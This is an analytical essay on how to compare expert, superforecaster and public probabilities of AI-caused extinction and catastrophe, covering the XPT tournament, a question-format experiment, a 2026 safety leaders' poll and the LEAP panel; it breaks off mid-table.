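These are the groups' median probabilities that AI will cause extinction by each date, with several measures of the gap between them. "Survival" means that AI doesn't cause extinction by that date.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |
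| Ratio of probabilities | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| Ratio of odds | 200 | 37 | 8.1 |
| Difference in log-odds | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Superforecasters' survival probability divided by experts' | 1.0002 | 1.011 | 1.027 |

The difference between the groups' estimates is more than a hundred times larger for 2100 than for 2030, but the ratio between them is far smaller. "Disagreement grows with the horizon" is therefore neither true nor false until the speaker says how to measure disagreement.

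The right measure depends on the purpose. For a planner weighing expected deaths, the disagreement about extinction by 2100 is much larger than the one about 2030. With a world population of eight billion, the gap amounts to about 1.6 million expected deaths by 2030 and 210 million by 2100. But the 2030 disagreement is larger for a superforecaster who asks what evidence would move them to the experts' median. They would need evidence 200 times as likely if extinction by 2030 will happen as if it won't, compared with only about eight times for extinction by 2100.

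The ratio probably shrinks because the experts expect the danger sooner, which makes the ratio very large at first and lets it fall as the superforecasters' risk catches up. The experts' median rises by about 0.054 percentage points per year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.038 per year over the next half-century. The superforecasters' median rises by 0.0015 per year and then 0.007. These rates are rough, because the median forecaster may be a different person at each date. But they suggest that the experts expect the most dangerous years to come before 2050 and the superforecasters expect them later, which fits the groups' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters.

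After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% without the assumption. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. Under the shared assumption, the groups disagree less as measured by the ratio of their medians, which falls from 8.9 to 6, but more as measured by the difference, which rises from 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

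A later project by the institute brought together 22 people who were either very concerned about AI or very sceptical of the danger. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%, a smaller gap both as a ratio and as a difference. But the thousand-year question also covered AI halving the population and greatly reducing wellbeing.

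The researchers looked for short-run events that might bring the two sides together. Karger said the best of these would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. If the concerned group moves down a point, to 24%, the ratio of its estimate to the sceptics' 0.1% falls only from 250 to 240, but if the sceptics move up a point instead, to 1.1%, the ratio falls to 23.

### Extinction, survival and the odds

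"Eight times" compares the two groups' median probabilities of the bad outcome. The same medians imply survival probabilities of 97% for the experts and 99.62% for the superforecasters, so one could equally report that the superforecasters think survival is 1.03 times as likely as the experts do. Both ratios are meaningful if the two groups share a probability scale. They differ so much only because one compares probabilities of the event and the other compares probabilities of its opposite.

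Percentage-point differences and odds ratios don't have this problem. Switching from extinction to survival changes the sign of the 2.62-point difference but not its size, and it turns the odds ratio of 8.1 into 1/8.1. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities, which here is 7.9. The two ratios differ more as the risks increase. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians are 12% and 2.13%, a ratio of 5.6 in probability and 6.3 in odds.

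Comparing catastrophe with extinction raises the same difficulty as comparing the three dates. The groups differ by 9.9 percentage points on an AI catastrophe by 2100 and by only 2.6 on extinction, but the ratio between their forecasts is larger for extinction. Karger gave both comparisons in the interview and kept them separate, which is good practice and fairly unusual.

One good reason to prefer ratios is that probabilities multiply along a chain of events. The experts' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is 8%, and the superforecasters' is 4%. For extinction from nuclear weapons, the medians are 0.55% and 0.074%. The Forecasting Research Institute infers that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear conflict. Ratios suit this inference because they show how much the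 groups disagree at each step. If extinction would nearly always count as a catastrophe, dividing the medians gives the chance that a nuclear catastrophe leads to extinction, which is 6.9% for the experts and 1.9% for the superforecasters. The experts are twice as high on the first step and 3.7 times as high on the second, so the overall ratio is 2 × 3.7 = 7.4.

The same calculation gives a different result for AI. The experts' median probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', but their implied probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction is only 1.4 times as high (25% against 18%). So most of the disagreement about extinction by AI seems to be about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Dividing each person's answers would be better than dividing medians, and anyone could do it with the tournament's published data. Still, this split into two steps is only possible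 with ratios, not with differences in percentage points.

### What "eight times" takes for granted

Under shared distortion, the AI experts' median credence is still higher than the superforecasters' at all three dates and for both outcomes. With 88 superforecasters, the 0.38% median could be the rounded midpoint of two answers, such as 0.25% and 0.5%. The order would still hold, because neither answer could be above about 0.76%, well below the experts' 3%.

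The eightfold ratio holds only if people report their credences without distortion. The ratio of the median credences would be 62 if everyone reported the square root of their credence, and 2.8 if everyone reported the square. Even without any distortion, the 8 is less exact than it looks. If the two middle superforecasters did write 0.25% and 0.5%, the experts' median is 12 times the first answer and 6 times the second. Hadshar rounds the ratio to "around 10 times".

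More basically, the two groups may not distort their credences in the same way. Experts might write higher numbers than superforecasters do for the same small credence. According to the announcement, people who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Such a habit would produce that pattern, but so would some people thinking the world is more fragile than others do.

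Two results count against the idea that experts inflate every small probability. For extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, the experts' median was 0.004% and the superforecasters' was 0.0043%. For a catastrophe from natural pathogens, Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters' median was slightly higher than the experts', at 1% against 0.85%. Karger drew a similar conclusion from the asteroid result. But asteroids have a known history, and people who look up the same frequency will write down the same number however they usually express their beliefs. Agreement on asteroids is therefore weaker evidence about how the groups report beliefs they have to form from arguments.

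The "eight times" claim is defensible only if both groups use the shared probability scale and their reports equal their credences, even at 0.38%. Superforecasters have earned some trust in how they use numbers, but mostly on questions whose answers aren't so close to zero. Karger said that most evidence on how to ask for forecasts comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities. An experiment run alongside the tournament found that the format of the question could change the public's estimates of very low probabilities by several orders of magnitude.

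Results so far don't help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy had no clear relation to a person's forecasts of extinction. These scores compare reported probabilities with events, so we can't use them to tell whether someone who wrote 0.38% believed it.

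The eightfold gap in reported probability also did not produce a similar gap in what people said they would do. When asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. These choices depend on how likely people thought each disaster was and how much good they thought the extra money or researchers would do.

### Do the groups differ most on AI?

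The announcement says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms". The medians for extinction by 2100 show why that qualification matters. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk.

| Risk | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 |
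| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.48 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

In percentage points, the gap between the groups is by far the largest for AI. As a ratio or in log-odds, the gap is much larger for engineered pathogens, and the gaps for AI and nuclear weapons are about the same. The pathogen figures are less reliable than the others. The organisers moved those questions from the main tournament to separate surveys because funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament, and seven answered the one after it. The median of seven answers is one person's answer, and a different seven experts could easily have given a ratio of 30 or 300. Surveying more biorisk experts would make the median more reliable, but it wouldn't settle whether to describe the gap as 0.99 percentage points or a factor of 100.

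Some comparisons between gaps hold on any scale. If the experts' median for one risk is at least as high as their median for another, and the superforecasters' median is at least as low, the first gap contains the second. An increasing function keeps all four medians in order, so the first gap can't become narrower than the second. The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons can be checked this way for each outcome and date.

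| Outcome | AI medians | Nuclear medians | Wider gap in points | Wider gap as a ratio | Wider gap on every scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% and 0.02% | 0.001% and 0.02% | AI, barely | AI | AI |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% and 1.1% | 0.01% and 0.12% | AI | AI | Neither |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | 0.074% and 0.55% | AI | AI, barely | Neither |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% and 0.35% | 0.5% and 1% | Nuclear | AI | Neither |
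| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% and 5% | 1.83% and 3.4% | AI | AI | AI |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% and 12% | 4% and 8% | AI | AI | AI |

Apart from the small doubt about midpoints, the institute could have made a stronger claim about catastrophe than it did. By 2050 and by 2100, the groups are further apart on AI than on nuclear weapons under any rescaling that applies the same function to everyone's answers. For extinction by 2100, the outcome most people quote, the claim needs its qualification. The gap on engineered pathogens contains the one on nuclear weapons, since 0.01% and 1% lie on either side of 0.074% and 0.55%. But neither the AI gap nor the pathogen gap contains the other, so "the groups differ most on AI" holds in percentage points but not under every rescaling.

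None of the three AI extinction gaps contains another either, so under shared distortion there is no fact about whether the disagreement over extinction by AI grows or shrinks between 2030 and 2100.

### Eleven orders of magnitude within one group

The ratio of 8 compares the two groups' medians, but answers within the groups differ by much more. The highest probability a superforecaster gave for extinction by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Six superforecasters answered exactly 0%, so no finite ratio describes the full range of their answers.

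Apart from two much lower figures, the AI experts' answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Among everyone in the tournament who gave a figure above zero for 2100, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000.

The eleven orders of magnitude come mostly from the bottom of the scale, where the numbers are hardest to interpret. Matching the lowest answer to a reference draw would require an urn with about 100 billion balls. A person who writes one in 100 billion and a person who writes one in a million may hold very different opinions, or they may both mean "this won't happen" and use different numbers of zeros for emphasis. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between experts and superforecasters seems trivial beside the differences within each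 group, but that comparison depends mostly on these very low answers.

Which group disagrees more internally also depends on the scale, like the answer to the question about horizons. In percentage points, the AI experts are more divided, because their answers run most of the way from 0% to 100%. At least half the superforecasters wrote 0.38% or less, so those answers are within 0.38 points of one another. In orders of magnitude, the superforecasters are at least as divided as the experts.

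Because the answers are so scattered, the medians also depend heavily on who is in the group. Among the fifth of participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. The ratio is 2.7 instead of 7.9, and the gap is 0.15 percentage points instead of 2.62. Only five experts were in that top fifth, so the smaller ratio isn't a better estimate than the larger one. Hadshar also warns that the superforecasters' high scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

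An analyst could describe both the gap and the overlap between the groups without choosing a scale. They could pair each of the 29 AI experts with each of the 88 superforecasters, which makes 2,552 pairs, and find the share in which the expert gave the higher probability. A share of 50% would mean that neither group tended to give higher answers, and 100% would mean that every expert's answer was higher than every superforecaster's. Applying the same increasing function to every answer wouldn't change the share, and answers of 0% would cause no trouble.

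### Setting the tournament beside other surveys

Everyone in the tournament answered the same questions in the same months, which makes their estimates easier to compare with each other than with estimates from other sources. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates had covered outcomes ranging from a nuisance to extinction. The definition of an AI catastrophe ran to about three pages.

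Hadshar, for example, compares the superforecasters with the philosopher Toby Ord, who published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), and says that they agree on the ratios between risks but not on their size. Ord put the risk from AI at 10%, from nuclear war at 0.1% and from natural causes at 0.01%, so his AI risk is 100 times his nuclear risk, which is 10 times his natural risk. The superforecasters' medians give ratios of about 5 and 17. The two sets of estimates agree only on the order of the three risks, and even there they cover different outcomes, because Ord estimated the chance of losing humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which can happen without extinction.

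A more recent poll covered people at the other end of the range of opinion. In February 2026, before a Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody gave less than 5%.

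The AI safety leaders' 25% is about eight times the tournament experts' 3%, which is in turn about eight times the superforecasters' figure. But the first ratio compares probabilities of different events. The poll of safety leaders didn't name a cause, so an answer could include nuclear war or a pandemic. It also counted disempowerment, which the tournament excluded. If the respondents were coherent, their median for extinction by AI was therefore at most 25%, and it could be far lower. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment a much greater danger.

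Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they are today are gone. Another asked how much control most people have over their own lives now. Two respondents could therefore have the same credences about what will happen and still give different percentages. No assumption about distortion accounts for this difference, because the percentages are credences in different propositions.

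The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a closer match because its hundred-year question also counts disempowerment, although it names AI as the cause. The poll's median and mean are each about 20 points above the survey's, which are 5% and 14.4%, but the poll's median is 5 times the survey's and its mean is 2.4 times the survey's. So the claim that "AI safety leaders are five times as worried as AI researchers" depends on comparing medians rather than means, and on treating two different questions as the same.

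The samples differ even more than the questions. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and people rarely build a career on preventing a disaster they think very unlikely. The organisers published answers only from those who agreed to publication. One commenter objected that the invitees came largely from a single school of thought about AI safety, and guessed that it represents about 30% of thinking in the field. The rise from 3% in 2022 to 25% in 2026 therefore does not show a change in expert opinion, because the two polls drew on different populations and no one has shown that any of the same people answered both.

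## The question-format experiment: 5% or 1 in 15 million

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of one sample about the same events twice, with a different answer format each time. This is a cleaner comparison than any between separate polls.

The institute surveyed 912 US college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%). In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said his first thought was to wonder what the superforecasters and experts had added.

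In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, which makes both less likely than a random newborn becoming president. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530.

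### What held and what moved

| | Percentages | "1 in X" with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| Difference in percentage points | 3 | 0.0000033 | 900,000-fold |
| Ratio of the two medians | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25-fold |

The estimated probability of extinction from any cause stayed above that of extinction by AI, but coherence nearly guarantees this order because extinction by AI is one way of going extinct. Comparing two separate dangers, such as AI and nuclear war, would be a harder test of whether the order stays the same when the question format changes.

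The ratio of the AI median to the overall extinction median is more surprising, because it hardly changed while both medians fell by a factor of more than 500,000. An increasing function can change a ratio almost arbitrarily. Perhaps people settle on a probability for extinction as a whole and then give AI a share of it, about 40% in one format and 50% in the other. If so, they may hold the share more firmly than either probability, and researchers could ask directly how likely it is that AI will be the cause if humanity goes extinct by 2100. The answers would probably lie in the middle of the scale, where forecasters have had the most practice. But two pairs of medians are weak evidence, and the ratio of two medians may differ from the typical person's ratio.

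The ratio can't hold along the whole scale. Dividing every answer by 600,000 would turn a coin toss into a 1-in-1.2-million event, but the list of examples gave it as 1 in 2. If a single increasing function linked the two formats and respondents gave coin tosses 50% in both, answers from 5% to 50% in the percentage format would have to correspond to answers from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 2 in the other.

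The level of the public's answers changed with the question format, and so did the public's position relative to the other groups. In percentages, the public's median for extinction was 5%, five times the superforecasters' 1%. In the "1 in X" format, the public's answer was 1 in 15 million, and the superforecasters' 1% is 150,000 times as high. This second comparison mixes formats, because the tournament asked superforecasters for percentages. It still shows a limit on the assumption of shared distortion, because people can share one function from credence to report only if they answered in the same format. Two sets of percentages reasonably support the inference that the public is more worried than the superforecasters, but nobody knows whether two sets of "1 in X" answers would support it.

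### One number written two ways

Percentages and "1 in X" are two ways of writing the same probabilities, so 5% is 1 in 20, and 1 in 15 million is about 0.0000067%. Scale type concerns which different sets of numbers represent a person's beliefs equally well, and converting an answer between these formats doesn't produce a different set. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that credence is merely ordinal.

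Likewise, if a Celsius thermometer reads 10° and a Fahrenheit thermometer in the same room reads 900°, at least one of them is broken. The discrepancy is not evidence about whether temperature has an arbitrary zero.

The experiment does bear on r = f(c), the path from credence to report. The function f may differ between percentages and "1 in X", in which case at least one format distorts people's reports of their beliefs. Or c may have changed because the examples helped people think about the question. Or perhaps many respondents had no settled credence in extinction and made up a number to suit the format. Such a group would have no median credence for either 5% or 1 in 15 million to describe.

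In his interview, Karger demonstrated how examples can change a belief. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then gave her the figure for lightning. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does nowadays, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. Her estimate rose at least fourteenfold, so an example of a rare event doesn't always lower people's answers. A researcher who saw only her two numbers couldn't tell whether she had reasoned her way to a new belief or just changed how she filled in the form.

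The format's one purely arithmetical effect is on means. Suppose three people answer 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The mean of their probabilities is about 1 in 30, but averaging the three values of X instead gives 1 in 333,670. The median is 1 in 1,000 either way, because turning p into 1/p reverses the order and leaves the same person in the middle. The institute reported medians, so this effect did not enter its results.

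### Notation, examples or a second attempt

In the second survey, respondents wrote "1 in X" instead of a percentage, saw ten examples, and were answering for the second time. Any of these three changes could have lowered their estimates.

The notation might do so because people usually meet the two formats in different contexts. Percentages appear in election forecasts and weather reports, mostly for things that have a fair chance of happening, while "1 in a million" suggests lotteries. A respondent who thinks an outcome is "possible but very unlikely" could therefore write 2% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that readers comparing a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance may also take the larger denominator for the larger risk. A frightened respondent who made that mistake would write a very large X and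 be counted as an optimist. The mistake can't have been general, though, because respondents would then have given AI a smaller X than extinction as a whole, and they gave it a larger one.

The examples might also have anchored people's answers, pulling them towards the numbers shown even if those numbers had no bearing on the question. When the institute tried a version of the follow-up without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger suggested that these people are either badly miscalibrated or trying to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, they were using the list as a scale of words, with the lowest entry standing for "hardly any chance". Their answer would rank the risk below the other entries, but its numerical value would depend on which examples the institute had listed.

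Anchors can raise answers too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were exactly 5%. The form may also suggest a range, since a percentage box brings to mind whole numbers from 0 to 100.

To separate these causes, a survey would assign people at random to one of four forms and take only their first answers:

| | No examples | Rare events as examples |
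|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | The original question | Lightning shown as 0.0003% |
| **1 in X** | New | The follow-up's question |

If the notation is responsible, both groups in the bottom row should give tiny numbers, and if the examples are responsible, both groups in the right-hand column should give them. A third column with only common examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a particular number on a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident, would show whether people respond to having examples at all or to how rare the events are. With random assignment, a clear difference between the groups' medians would have to come from the form, even under private distortion.

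The four groups could differ in what they believe or only in what they write. To help find out which, researchers could ask everyone afterwards whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of a thousand. If people who had written 5% and people who had written 1 in 15 million gave the same answers, the question format would have affected only the numbers they reported. However, the urn is also an example and could anchor their answers. Researchers would therefore have to vary the number of balls at random, from twenty to many millions, and check that the share of people who think extinction is more likely than the draw rises steadily as the number of balls increases.

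### Do researchers who write 5% mean a tiny number?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked for percentages and gave no examples, so the institute's result is an obvious reason to doubt the survey's median of 5%. Grace responds with four arguments in the AI Impacts FAQ.

One is that 5% would be an odd way to round a tiny number. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. This seems right about rounding, and the experiment doesn't refute it, because a median can fall a long way without many people moving from 5% to almost nothing. Suppose that 49 people out of 100 write 1% and 51 write 5%. When asked again in the other format, the 49 who wrote 1% and two who wrote 5% write 1 in 15 million, and the other 49 write 1 in 20. The median has dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million, although only two of the people who wrote 5% gave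 a lower answer. An analyst with both answers from each person could measure how common the movement Grace doubts is by counting how many went from at least 5% to, say, less than 1 in 1,000.

People can also arrive at 5% without rounding. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she put it at perhaps 15%. Khan may have meant 15% literally, but someone who uses a percentage to mean "fairly low" has no tiny number in mind to round, and may write 5% or 15% as readily as 1%.

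Grace then asks, if 5% means less than 1%, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? Many respondents gave these higher numbers, and she thinks it would be strange if those answers were also confused attempts to write something minuscule. She adds that it would also be strange if many people's true probabilities were above 10% and few were around 5%.

The argument protects the high answers from this worry better than it protects the median of 5%. On the long-run question, 42.2% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 37.8% gave 10% or more. Even if everyone in the last group meant what they wrote, the median credence could still be below 1%. That would happen if everyone who wrote less than 5%, along with two fifths of the middle group, had credences below 1%. The rest of the middle group, 12% of all respondents, would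 still be between 5% and 10%, so the distribution would have no strange gap. This scenario requires a great deal of distortion at the low end, including from people who wrote 3% or 4%, and it may well be false, but it doesn't require anyone to have written 50% for a minuscule probability.

Her third argument is that only one study had observed the effect, as far as she knew when she wrote in 2025, and that the effect was extreme and surprising. She adds that even if it turned out to be common among people with a strong quantitative education, that wouldn't show that the low answers were more reliable. The caution about a single study is fair, but the effect is so large that a much weaker version would still matter. A 750-fold fall, a thousandth the size of the one observed, would turn 5% into 0.0067%. The follow-up with the shorter list supports her doubt about reliability, since an answer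 that depends on where the list stops is a poor measure of anybody's credence. But doubts about the low answers give us no reason to trust the percentages, and we need such a reason before we can say that the median researcher's credence is 5%.

The last argument is that if examples of rare events reliably and lastingly lowered people's estimates to tiny numbers, people who had thought hard about AI would often have come across such examples and cut their estimates. In the survey, the respondents who had thought most about the subject put the risk about as high as the others did, or somewhat higher. But people who already find a danger plausible have more reason to think about it, which could hide a drop caused by the thinking. People can also read about AI without coming across examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

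The tournament is better evidence for Grace here, because it followed people over time. Its participants argued about extinction for months, and the AI experts' median fell by half, a tiny change compared with the 750,000-fold difference between the question formats. The superforecasters are also used to small numbers, and some of them wrote extremely small ones, but half of them put extinction by AI at 0.38% or more. Practised people can evidently write a tiny number in a percentage box when they want to. But all the participants answered in percentages, so the tournament shows how discussion and practice affect answers in that format, not what the participants would have written in the other one.

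### Would the experts move too?

Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. A staff member, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups. Most of the experts had already formed views, so the question format has less room to influence their answers, and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public.

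That is plausible, but even a smaller drop could reverse the order of the two groups. Suppose the other format lowered the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both far less than the public's fall. The superforecasters would be at about 1 in 260,000 and the experts at 1 in 330,000. The experts would go from being eight times as worried as the superforecasters to slightly less worried, although neither group had learnt anything new about AI. Ruling this out requires asking both groups the question in the other format.

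People who know a subject well can still struggle to put numbers on it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with medical specialists on cancer of the oesophagus. When asked to mark their probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, the specialists felt that the line gave them little to go by, and they seemed inclined to space their marks to look neat. When asked instead to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, few could, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The researchers also tried lotteries, which are related to the reference draw, but these took far too long for a project that needed several thousand probabilities. Time is much less of a problem for a survey about AI, which needs only a handful.

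Random error is another possible reason why small credences turn into larger reports. According to the theory in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people judge a probability by sampling instances and counting how many fit, and now and then they misread one. If an event has probability p and each instance has a chance d of being misread, the expected share that seems to fit is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

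For a very unlikely event, nearly all the mistakes are in one direction, and the average answer is close to d however small p is. With d at 5%, a credence of 1 in 15 million would produce an average report of about 5%. The average report increases with p as long as d is below one half, so the error is a kind of shared distortion if everyone has the same d.

The theory fits the public's answers badly. If both credences were tiny and d were the same for both questions, the median reports for extinction and extinction by AI should have been nearly equal, but they were 5% and 2%. If we treat those medians as averages, d can't be above 2%, because no average report can be lower than d. Solving the equation for p with a report of 5% then gives a credence in extinction between 3.1% and 5%. This calculation fails if d is higher for the broader question. The theory may also not apply to extinction,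 because participants in the paper's experiment were asked about the weather on a random day in Ireland, which they could judge from memory.

### Later work on small probabilities

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways of asking for low probabilities among its research priorities in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Karger described an experiment under way in 2024, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares methods of asking about events of low and middling probability. In forecasts from a few hundred people, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would last. He thought most people have no feel for the difference between 1% and 1 in a million, so he expected a range of examples to help.

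Such experiments need events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger hopes to extend them to questions with less relevant base rates, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Extinction has no base rate, and Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger finds the final step to it hard to make sense of. Greater accuracy is useful to a planner, but it doesn't show that people's earlier numbers misstated what they believed at the time. A method may bring people closer to the true rate of deaths from stings by teaching them about stings.

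Readers who replied to the institute's appeal suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. The range of options would need to vary between respondents, given what happened when the institute shortened its list. Readers also suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. Someone who put extinction from biological causes at 1% and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8% would see that they had attributed 80% of the biological extinction risk to natural pandemics.

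The same check could be applied to the 5%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers a figure in more than one format, and a questionnaire could do this with the respondent's own answer. A researcher who typed 5% would see "1 in 20, or five times in every hundred" and decide whether to keep that answer. Counting how many respondents lowered their answers doesn't require comparing answers between people. If many did, that would be a reason for caution about reading the original median as a credence.

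## "Rapid progress means five times the risk": the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people a new set of questions about AI roughly once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three.

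People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered, while employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. The organisers weighted the answers to match the invited group and found that this hardly changed the results. A weighted median behaves like an ordinary median under shared distortion, because it is still the answer of whoever is in the middle once some people count for more than others.

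### Two futures and three dates

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* keeps the 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Panellists gave the probability that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress.

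Even the slow scenario includes some progress, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The panel's first survey described scenarios with the same names at length. In its slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. In its rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months, and a single AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel and turn it into a film.

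These are the median expert forecasts:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 | 5.4 |

The institute's headline is that rapid progress brings "a roughly 5x increase" in the probability of catastrophe. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The 2030 ratio is less reliable than the others because its denominator is very small. If the median under slow progress had been 0.1%, the ratio would have been 10, and at 0.05% it would have been 20. People have great trouble expressing probabilities that small, as the question-format experiment showed.

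"Five times" also depends on the comparison with slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians without assuming any speed of progress: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The medians under rapid progress are 3.3, 2.5 and 2 times these. Both sets of ratios are correct, but the smaller ones show how much worse than expected the risk would look if progress turned out to be rapid.

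The unconditional medians lie between the slow-progress and rapid-progress medians at every date, as we would expect from coherent respondents. A coherent person's overall probability of catastrophe is the average of their probabilities under each speed of progress, weighted by how likely they think each speed is. If they think slow progress is the safest and rapid progress the most dangerous, their overall probability must fall between their probabilities for those two cases. If this is true of every respondent, it is also true of the medians.

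Other conditional ratios use different baselines. The same 2026 post introduces a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which predict how the most capable AI will score on an index of capabilities in six months. Conditional on a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own prediction, the models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were higher than their unconditional forecasts by a combined factor of 1.42. A slightly better score than expected is a much weaker assumption than rapid progress, so the gap between 1.42 and 12.5 isn't evidence that the AI models' forecasts depend less on speed than the experts' forecasts do.

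None of these ratios measures what would happen if somebody slowed AI down. A respondent who supposes that progress is rapid may also suppose other conditions that would tend to come with it, such as weak regulation or an international race. Speed itself probably accounts for some of the five-fold gap, since panellists wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the panel's question doesn't separate that effect from the rest.

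### A ratio of medians can be nobody's ratio

The institute divides the median answer under rapid progress by the median answer under slow progress. The result needn't describe any respondent. Suppose three people give these probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Personal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
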